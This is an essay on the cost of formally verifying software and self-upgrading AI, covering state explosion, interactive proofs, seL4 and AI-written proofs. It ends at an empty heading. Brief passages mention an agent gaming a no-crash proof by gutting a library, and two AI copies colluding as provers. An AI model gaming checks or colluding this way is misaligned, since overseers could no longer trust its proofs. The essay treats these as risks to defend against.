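Limiting the length of proofs helps in some ways. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) draws on earlier results that sufficiently strong theories have short proofs of their own "bounded consistency", meaning that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for a system that re-checks itself regularly, even though it falls short of full trust in everything a successor might prove.

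The obstacle remains even when proof length is limited. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P may have to be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. If that length grew only as a fixed power of k and the length of P, with known constants, researchers could calculate when the obstacle affects a system with a given amount of computing power.

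## How fast does checking get harder as a system grows?

For a machine with finite memory, checking is decidable, but the number of cases can make it impractical. A system with 10 on-off flags has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and one with 100 flags has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that examined a billion states a second would take about a microsecond to check the first system and about 40 trillion years to check the second.

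Every extra flag doubles the number of states, which engineers call state explosion. A single 64-bit number in a program's memory counts as 64 flags. The time for an exhaustive check therefore grows exponentially with the system's size, and no fixed k in the formula T = c × Sᵏ / V can describe it. A checker a billion times faster could handle only 30 more flags in the same time.

### How to avoid visiting every state

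Model checking is the standard way to search a system's states automatically. The checker looks for a sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden state, such as two processes writing to the same file at once. If it finds one, it prints the sequence, which engineers can use for debugging. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who invented the method in the early 1980s, review it in *Model Checking*. For a widely used class of requirements, the search takes time proportional to the number of states and the steps between them, but each added on/off flag can double the number of states. Listing states one by one works for about a million states, which a system with only 20 flags can reach.

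Symbolic methods describe a whole set of states at once. The phrase "flag 1 is on" covers half of all the states, however many flags there are. A common form of description is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a kind of flowchart that tests one flag at a time and merges the parts that repeat. Researchers used BDDs to verify some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the record past 10¹²⁰, equivalent to about 400 flags. These systems had to be regular enough to have short descriptions. Multiplication is a basic computer operation, but the BDD for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever order it tests the bits in.

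Another symbolic method turns the question of whether a system can fail within a given number of steps into a logical formula. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 memory elements and 9,499 inputs, which became a formula with four million variables. The solver found the shortest failure, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If it had found no failure within 37 steps, one at step 38 would still have been possible. To rule out longer failures this way, engineers need to know how many steps are enough to cover every reachable state, and that number seems hard to compute.

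Abstraction discards detail that a check doesn't need. For example, to check that an elevator never moves with its doors open, a checker can probably ignore which floor the elevator is on. The simplified system must be able to do everything the real one can, so if it never reaches a forbidden state, neither does the real one. It may also do things the real one can't, which leads to false alarms. After a false alarm, the checker restores enough detail to rule it out and tries again. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked on such tools for twelve years, warns that this loop can keep adding detail without ever reaching a proof.

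Symmetry can reduce the number of states to check by far more. Suppose ten identical machines can each be idle, waiting or working, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. If it makes no difference which machine is doing what, the checker only needs to track how many are idle, waiting and working, which leaves 66 cases. For 100 machines, the number falls from about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 5,151. But if the ten machines stand in a ring and each passes work to the next, the checker can only treat rotations of the ring as equivalent, and 5,934 cases remain. An AI that runs as many identical copies may therefore be easier to check than its size suggests, until the copies start to specialize and the symmetry is lost.

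Checkers can also avoid exploring every ordering of events that don't affect one another, but Donaldson notes that the number of remaining states typically still grows exponentially with the number of components.

The remaining option is to check the parts separately, as Simon's nearly decomposable systems would allow. Each part then needs an assumption about how the rest will behave, and Sifakis writes that working out these assumptions may take as much work as checking the whole system at once. He expects any fully general method of this kind to be impractical, and recommends looking for particular properties and designs where checking the parts separately works. One such property is freedom from deadlock, in which components wait for one another forever. The tool D-Finder first confirms that no component can get stuck by itself. If the diagram of which components interact also contains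 no loops, the whole system is free of deadlock, and the tool can establish this without examining the combined states.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a program reads 100 flags and quickly gives an answer, and we want to know whether any input makes it fail. Finding such an input might mean trying 10³⁰ of them, but anyone who has one can prove that the program can fail by running it once on that input. The 67-million-item list that de Gouw and colleagues built for TimSort was evidence of this kind. Computer scientists put such questions in the class NP, which means that every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question.

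Verification usually needs the opposite claim, that no input causes a failure. Deciding whether this claim is true is a co-NP problem, which means that a "no" answer has a short certificate, in this case a single failing input. An input that succeeds is almost no evidence for the claim. A proof would certify a "yes" answer, but no known proof method always keeps proofs short.

SAT solvers show this in practice. To show that a formula has no solution, a solver can use a rule called resolution, which concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". If repeated steps end in a contradiction, no solution exists, and the list of steps is the certificate. This list can be exponentially longer than the formula. The largest certificates at recent SAT competitions had reached about a terabyte, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024), and *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*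 (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) mentions some that may run to petabytes. A cleverer kind of proof might be shorter, but a proof system with short, quickly checkable certificates for every unsolvable formula exists only if NP and co-NP are the same class, as *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) points out. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are.

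A better-known question is whether NP equals P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. It was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. If the two classes are equal, finding a failing input and ruling one out would both take polynomial time, although the exponent could be too high to be practical. If they differ, there are families of cases that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, but an engineer still wouldn't know whether a particular program belongs to one of them.

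### A check much cheaper than the computation

For some problems, checking an answer is so cheap that a system can do it every time. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a famous example in 1977. Suppose a program has multiplied two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with n = 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. The schoolbook method takes n³, or a billion, multiplications, so repeating it would double the cost. Freivalds' test works as follows:

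1. Pick a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. Each step takes a million multiplications.
3. Multiply C by r, which takes another million.
4. Accept C if the two final lists match, and reject it otherwise.

The lists always match if C is right. If C is wrong, the table of errors, AB − C, has a nonzero entry somewhere. Changing the digit of r that multiplies this entry changes the result for that row, so at most one of the digit's two values can make the lists match. The test therefore misses a wrong answer at most half the time, and each further round with a new random list halves that bound. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the original work, and miss an error less than one time in a million.

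The test's advantage grows with the size of the tables. If S is the number of entries, the schoolbook method has k = 1.5 and the test has k = 1. Faster ways of multiplying narrow the gap, but the test still takes less computation for large enough tables. Running a neural network is mostly multiplying such tables. With some allowance for rounding, the test could confirm that a computer had done a network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's answer was good.

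Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea into a general method, called program checking, in the late 1980s. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* says that a checker must always accept if the program is correct on every input, and must almost certainly reject if the program gives a wrong answer on the current input. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may do either, because it only needs to protect the user from a wrong answer on this input. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run faster than any program that solves the problem, so that it couldn't just be a second copy of the program with the same bug.

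A self-upgrading system can therefore use a fast new routine that nobody has verified, as long as it checks each result and goes back to the old routine whenever a check fails. Only the checker and the old routine need proofs. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, can work in a similar way. Choosing the best instructions is often an NP-hard problem, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, but the checker only has to confirm that the chosen instructions are correct, not that they are the best. The method is less useful when there is no time to fall back after a failure, and it requires a problem with a definite right answer.

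### A weak checker and a powerful prover

Freivalds' test relies on random choices that a faulty program can't predict. Interactive proofs extend this approach to much harder claims by letting a verifier question a prover. The verifier is an ordinary computer with limited time. The prover can have unlimited computing power, but the verifier doesn't assume its answers are correct.

Suppose a formula over 100 flags is true exactly when a design fails, and the prover claims that the formula is never true. A certificate might be far too long to read, so the two sides instead turn the formula into a polynomial f. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The claim is now that f adds up to 0 over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. They do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p of about 10⁴⁰.

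1. The prover leaves the first flag as an unknown, X, adds up f over every setting of the other 99, and sends the resulting polynomial g(X).
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, as the claim requires.
3. The verifier picks a random number r below p, sets the first flag to r, and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, with the second flag as the new unknown.
4. After 100 rounds every flag has a random value, and the verifier works out f at that point without help.

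If the claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the wrong one almost certainly has a wrong value at r. The prover then has to defend that value with another wrong polynomial, and this repeats until the false claim is about a number that the verifier can compute. If no polynomial has a degree above 1,000, a false claim passes at most once in 10³⁵ attempts.

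In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time verifier can check through such an exchange. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of these problems is whether a set of machines running side by side can ever reach a forbidden state, so the theorem covers many of the questions that cause state explosion. The theorem also counts against Gumbau Mezquita's view that a supervisor weaker than an AI can only inspect samples of its behavior.

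The prover in the example still has to start by adding up 2⁹⁹ values for each polynomial coefficient it needs, unless it knows a shortcut. Couillard and colleagues attribute the protocols' lack of practical use to this workload, since textbook provers try every possibility. They instead built a prover on top of a program that uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which keeps the extra work proportional to the work the program already does. The verifier's running time was negligible, and the chance of error was at most one in ten billion.

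Czerner and colleagues have since done the same for arbitrary resolution proofs. On formulas with up to 250 variables, their verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. The verifier questions two provers that must not communicate, but it cannot make sure that they don't. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend the protocol for safety but not for security. Two copies of an AI that both wanted an upgrade approved would be poor provers. The single-prover protocol above doesn't have this weakness, but like all of these methods it needs a claim already stated in formal terms.

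### Young's result on checking one's own rules

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) applies complexity theory to AI systems that follow written principles. In Young's model, a set of rules contains n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints limit which meanings can go together. The question is whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

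Young gives the example of an AI that must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. An AI that provides whatever users request needs the conversation history, so it can't also refuse to record conversations. An AI that corrects misconceptions must also serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

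If n terms have two possible meanings each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether a set of rules has a consistent reading is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about formulas made of three-part clauses such as "x, or not y, or z". Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, its two truth values become the term's two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint. The rules then have a consistent reading exactly when the formula has a solution, so a method that quickly decided this for every set of rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

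The name "semantic self-verification" overstates what this model covers. The model tests whether the rules are consistent, but leaves out what the AI does and which reading the rule writers intended. In the example, the AI would pass with any of five readings. Young recognizes the problem and proposes a stricter test, in which all consistent readings must agree on the terms that matter for safety. An AI that found two conflicting readings should stop and ask a person. Young conjectures that this test is even harder, since it combines a question in NP with one in co-NP.

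Young also argues that an AI that answers quickly under complex rules can't have checked them completely. I don't think this follows. Assuming that P and NP differ, NP-hardness concerns the worst case as n grows. A computer can still try all the readings of 20 ambiguous terms in well under a second, and SAT solvers often handle far larger problems, like the circuit formula with four million variables. Designers can also check a fixed set of rules once, before anyone uses the system. Young answers such points by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, because adversaries look for it. This argument has some force if users can add terms and constraints through their requests, but adversaries can't make a fixed set of rules harder to check.

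The paper's practical advice seems sounder. Young suggests keeping principles separate where possible and giving them an if-then structure, so that settling one meaning settles the next. For logical formulas of this type, known as Horn clauses, a computer can check whether a solution exists in time proportional to the formula's length.

### What greater intelligence can change

An AI that writes its own upgrades can choose designs that are easier to check. Suppose 100 machines share a file and must never write to it at the same time. A designer could let each machine decide from its own flags when to write, but then the checker has to search the combinations. Alternatively, the machines could pass around a single token, with only the holder allowed to write. The proof then needs to show only that there is one token at the start and that no step creates another. This proof is just as short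 for a million machines, and the designer can deliver it with the code.

The statement that there is always exactly one token is an invariant, a fact that every step preserves. Finding good invariants takes insight, so it is one task that a smarter system should do better. Donaldson already finds large language models "shockingly good" at producing invariants and proofs, and a proof checker can reject the bad ones.

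Making an AI smarter doesn't change the worst case. If NP and co-NP differ, then in any proof system there are true claims of the form "no input causes a failure" whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the claims' length. Even a smarter prover couldn't find short proofs of these claims, because none exist. With an interactive proof, the verifier wouldn't have to read a long proof, but unless P = PSPACE, some claims would still take the prover more than polynomial time. It remains uncertain how often useful upgrades lead to such claims. Multiplication circuits give a slight reason for concern, because engineers need them and BDDs fail on them, but other methods might still work.

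## What has it cost people to prove large software correct?

Complexity theory describes worst cases, so the few large proofs people have finished give a better idea of how much work it takes to verify ordinary, useful software. Most of the evidence from before AI could write proofs comes from two projects: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language.

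### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a small program that runs with full access to the hardware and controls how all the other programs use it. A fault in the kernel can therefore damage anything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C do only what a specification allows.

The proof involved three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation. The executable specification, generated from a Haskell prototype, adds how the kernel carries it out. The C code is the version that runs. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel switch to any thread (a strand of a program) that is ready, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread.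 The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

The proof links these descriptions by refinement. A detailed description refines an abstract one if the abstract one permits everything the detailed one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R, where R(a, s) means that the abstract state a corresponds to the detailed state s. They then showed, for every step the system can take, that

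if R(a, s) holds and the detailed version can go from s to s′, the abstract version can go from a to some a′ for which R(a′, s′) holds.

Every run of the detailed version therefore matches a permitted run, however long it lasts. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code also refines the abstract one.

The team also proved that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, even if a program sends it malicious requests. These guarantees depend on the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code being correct. The guarantees are also only as strong as the specification. For example, a kernel that always left the processor idle would satisfy the scheduling rule above.

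The team later removed most of the need to trust the compiler by comparing the compiled machine code with the C. Klein (2014) puts the effort at about two person-years. They had first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but the verified kernel crashed. The seL4 and CompCert proofs were not wrong, but they didn't cover the scripts that join the compiled pieces into one program. Those scripts relied on behavior of the old compiler that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

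### Twenty person-years

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. The refinement proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines for every line of C, and the whole proof development is 200,000. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

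Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos. The kernel and its proof cost $362 per line, less than the $1,000 per line that Klein gives as the industry's rule of thumb for a less demanding certification.

Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, and establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two refinement steps. One invariant is that if a program holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread is waiting for a reply. To prove an invariant like this, the team had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks it.

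Once the refinement proof was done, some further properties took much less work to prove. A proof that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove this for the abstract specification and carry the result down to the code. Klein estimates that working directly on the C would have taken about ten times as long. By 2015 the seL4 proofs totaled about 500,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, although the kernel was still only about 10,000 lines long.

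CompCert's main theorem is that if a C program has well-defined behavior, the compiled program behaves the same way. Donaldson gives CompCert's size as 42,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. About 6,000 lines are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 are proof. That is a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler, far fewer than for seL4. The comparison is rough because CompCert's programmers wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own language, which is much easier to reason about than C.

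The two projects look more alike in lines written per person-year. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports 50,000 lines and four person-years for CompCert, or 12,500 lines per person-year. The figure for seL4 is about 10,000. Before AI, how much software could be checked to this standard depended mainly on the number of trained people, who worked at roughly the same pace on these two very different programs.

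### Does proof grow with the square of size?

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) tried to predict the length of a proof from the statement to be proved. They analyzed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other projects, one on a Java-like language and the other on SAT solvers.

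The size of a statement was the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those depend on. By this measure, even a short statement about the whole kernel can count as very large. The size of a proof was its line count plus that of every lemma it relied on within the same project. In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. On the curve for seL4's basic invariants, a statement with 400 definitions needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one with 800 needs about 24,300.

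*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) reports that R², the share of the variation in proof size that a fitted curve accounts for, ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. The worst result came from lemmas that mentioned the entire kernel specification but stated something general that hardly depended on it. After the team left out definitions that a proof never used, R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. This corrected measure can be calculated only once a proof is finished, so it can help explain the size of existing proofs but can't predict the size of new ones. The 15,018 data points also overlap heavily, because a lemma's proof is counted again in every larger result that uses it, and this may make the fit look better than it should.

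Matichuk's explanation is that proving n properties about k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. If a program twice as long also has twice as many properties to maintain, the proof is four times as long. This matches the seL4 team's experience with invariants.

However, the measured law concerns single statements, and a system can have many separate ones. Suppose a proof about a system of size S takes a × S² lines, where a is a constant. If engineers divide the system into m equal parts and can state and prove what each part does by itself, the total is

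m × a × (S/m)² = a × S²/m.

Splitting a system into ten parts and proving each separately takes a tenth of the proof needed for the whole. If the parts stay the same size as the system grows, the total proof grows only in proportion to the system's size, S, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together.

CompCert comes close to this ideal. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how it translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behavior, and the proofs combine automatically because this preservation carries over from one pass to the next. A new pass between two existing languages therefore needs its own proof but doesn't change the others. For some optimizations, Leroy's team verified a small checker that inspects the pass's output each time, instead of verifying the pass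 itself. This is much like the program checkers of Blum and Kannan.

Kernels are harder to divide because their parts share data and rely on one another's invariants. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project who found that the interfaces between proof tasks "are rarely small or stable". Matichuk extends the law from statements to whole programs because earlier work found that specifications grow in proportion to code. He expects it to hold best for invariants over code without clear divisions, and estimates that a 100,000-line system of this kind might need tens of millions of lines of proof.

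### Extrapolating to a million lines

A program with a million lines is about 115 times as long as seL4. If effort grows in proportion to length (k = 1 in the formula T = c × Sᵏ / V), verifying it would take 115 times seL4's 20 person-years, or about 2,300 person-years. If effort grows with the square of length (k = 2), it would take about 264,000. A thousand specialists would need a little over two years under the first estimate and more than 260 years under the second.

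Neither number is a forecast, since both start from a single project that spent almost half its effort on reusable tools. Starting instead from the six person-years that Klein and colleagues expected for a second kernel gives about 690 and 79,000 person-years. The quadratic estimate also extends a pattern found within small systems far beyond the data and assumes that nobody divides the program into parts. Most of a million-line program might not need a proof of everything it does. AI is also changing the labor involved. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a small AI model can prove about half of a set of 660 seL4 theorems.

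Even the linear figure could be too low, for two reasons. The seL4 team designed the kernel to be provable, limited which features of C it could use, moved most device drivers outside it, and verified it for a single processor. Developers of ordinary large programs rarely accept such limits. Successful projects are also overrepresented in the record. The Verisoft-XT project tried to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V correct, which runs several operating systems on one machine, but gave up and demonstrated some of its methods on a small, idealized version instead.

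### What a change costs

A system that keeps upgrading itself must be re-verified after every upgrade. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would be hard to justify for real programs, partly because these inevitably change. They granted that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant program if it were sure to stay the same. But they argued that programming is discontinuous, and they saw no grounds for expecting a changed program to take less work to verify than the first version.

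The seL4 team kept track of what several changes cost:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Time to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| New system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | A day's work | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |
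| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change, adding reply capabilities, was small but took a lot of proof work. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, and a reply capability lets it answer one message. The existing proofs relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Reply capabilities appear whenever a message arrives and disappear after one use, so the team had to prove that those conditions also held in many new places. In some places they didn't hold, so the team had to prove special cases separately or change an invariant, and a changed invariant has to be proved again for the whole kernel.

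Even so, none of these changes took as much effort as the original proof. Adding interrupts and the features that came with them affected about half the code, but re-verification took only 32% of the time the team had already invested. De Millo and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about modified programs in general, and Yampolskiy's suspicion that slightly modified code is easier to re-prove was right for most small changes. But the discontinuity De Millo and colleagues described is real. Re-verifying the code after adding reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort, so six such changes would take about as much effort as the first proof. A system that made one such change a month would need 12 specialists working full time.

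The effort of updating a proof after a change depends mostly on how many existing invariants the change disturbs, which can't be judged from the amount of new code. A self-upgrading system could therefore choose, among equally useful upgrades, the one that disturbs the fewest invariants. It could also re-check every stored proof after each change, as the seL4 team does automatically, to find which ones need repair. Verified code also avoids one common kind of change, which is fixing bugs in how the code implements its specification.

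Re-verification can still hold back improvements that already work. The seL4 developers test new features in an experimental version and add them to the main kernel only after discussing the proof work with the verification team. By 2014, the fastest unverified version could pass a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version needed 227. Klein expected that proving the faster code correct would pose no fundamental difficulty, but the small gains didn't always justify the effort.

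More automatic tools have a different problem when code changes. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers annotate their code with specifications and hints, and the verifier uses a solver to find the proofs. The solver relies on rules of thumb that are sensitive to how the code and annotations are written. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a proof fail, even though the program behaves the same.

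Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, found that previously verified code in its production projects failed verification after small, apparently unrelated edits. Engineers working on its formally verified authorization engine, which decides who may do what, reported that the problem worsened as the codebase grew and eventually delayed releases. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about large projects, and note that such tools are still little used in practice because they take so much effort.

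Such failures make the verifier less complete, but they don't let bad code through. A self-upgrading system that relied on the verifier would reject or delay more good upgrades as its code grew, even if each change was small and correct.

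## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

Much of the 20 person-years behind the seL4 proof went into finding invariants and writing out long arguments about them. Large language models can now do both, though they often make mistakes. In most work, somebody would have to find those mistakes. But Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

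Suppose a proof needs 10,000 lemmas, and only one in 50 of a model's attempts at a lemma succeeds. The model will need about 500,000 attempts, and the checker will reject about 490,000 of them. The 10,000 that pass are as reliable as if the model had got each one right the first time, so an unreliable prover wastes computing power but doesn't make the result less sound.

Donaldson says the big change in ability came with the leading models of late 2025. With their help, he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

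### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project, OSS-Verify, with the company Theorem.

The project started from existing tests, so nobody had to write a specification for these libraries. Many open-source libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a service for fuzzing, or testing programs with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library comes with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the generated bytes to the library. A harness often can't check whether the library's answer is right, but a crash is always a failure, so "This program never crashes, whatever the input" can serve as the specification.

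Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behavior into crashes, so these count as failures too.
2. It combines the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a process. From these it generates a claim: on every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
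3. A Claude agent writes a proof of the claim in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new claim about the patched program, and the agent proves that one instead.

An agent could cheat at the last step by patching a library so that it did nothing and could not crash. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

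The proofs cover every possible input below 64 MB, which testing could never do because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. They also establish that the program stops on each input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but Claude proved that 239 harnesses do.

According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the finished proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the whole seL4 proof development. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project, so it apparently kept fewer than one in five. Line counts have become a poor measure of effort, though, because there is little need for machine-written proofs to be short.

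A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Press reports describe a 391-line C harness whose proof took about 630,000 lines, only a tenth of which concerned the harness itself. Much of the rest presumably concerns code that many programs share, such as the standard C library. If so, reusing proofs could save a great deal of work, since each shared part would need only one proof. Lim and colleagues list such reuse among the improvements still to come.

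The attempts at proof uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some cause a crash only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Another was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in the XML library libexpat. According to press reports, the project also planted seven bugs, and random testing missed five, though seven is too few to give a reliable rate. But if a bug can crash the harness on even one input under 64 MB, the no-crash claim is false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it.

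### What a no-crash proof leaves out

Each of these theorems covers every input to a harness, but a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to its library, so the proof can miss bugs that other calls would trigger. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that lets a program open a stream of data, read pieces of it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof that it never crashes succeeds. But the reading routine wrongly limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the part that is left. If a program asks twice for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, the second request runs 16 bytes past the end. Any ordinary program that reads in pieces could trigger this bug.

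Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input bytes as instructions for an arbitrary series of calls to the library. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a stream that is already closed. A proof about this harness covers every program that uses the library properly. One AI agent drafts the harness, while another uses a formal logic to write the rules about the order of calls. A final stage makes the harness and the rules agree.

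The team has built such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as challenges for AI provers. They are harder to prove than fuzz harnesses because they allow any number of calls, and the library's state carries over between calls. So the cheapest proofs so far are of fairly modest claims.

### Proving a whole kernel

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proved a stronger claim about a program that is harder to reason about. The program is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about three-quarters the size of seL4.

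The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world", apart from specified errors. Even this output depends on the kernel correctly loading programs, managing memory, reading the disk and sharing the processor. The theorem allows for eight processor cores working at once and for a power failure at any moment. It also covers unverified programs that a user runs in a sandbox, which may print anything but cannot damage the kernel.

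The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 180 lines for each of the kernel's 8,725 machine instructions. That is more than five times the ratio in the Anthropic project. During the work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

The two-person xv6 team finished in 102 days, including the time spent building the framework. If both worked on it every day, the total was a little over half a person-year. Per line of kernel code, that is about a twenty-seventh of the human effort seL4 took. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed to be provable, which made the team's work harder.

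The two projects proved different things. The seL4 team compared every operation of its kernel with an abstract specification. The xv6 theorem rules out wrong outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will ever produce any output or that one process won't leak data to another. But it covers the compiled program and several processor cores, while the original seL4 proof covered C code on a single processor. The comparison also leaves out the cost of computing.

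People still did a lot of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications, though they did not have to read the proofs. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The earlier result, in which a small AI model proved about half of 660 seL4 theorems, involved less of this work because the seL4 team had already built the framework and stated the theorems.

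Estimates of the reduction in labor vary widely. Theorem's *lf-lean*, from February 2026, describes an attempt to produce verified translations of all 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal proof. AI models translated 97% on their own. People solved six very difficult ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years, which would imply that AI reduced the human labor roughly three-hundredfold.

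The project behind the Lean proof assistant reports a much smaller gain (Lean, 2026). A proof about the borrow checker of the Move programming language, which stops programs from misusing references to data, took 27 working days with AI. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so the work went four or five times faster. Both projects estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, but the difference between their speedups is too large to come from errors in those estimates alone. Translating a textbook has a ready-made specification for every statement, which may explain much of the difference.

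AI provers have also moved beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering the whole run of a compiled Linux program on x86, a much more widely used processor family whose instructions are harder to model. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the Signal messenger's code for a third processor family. One agent, guided by people, writes the specifications. Other agents look for proofs, which count only if Lean's checker accepts them against the approved specification. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines and cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

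According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### How much growth would this pay for?

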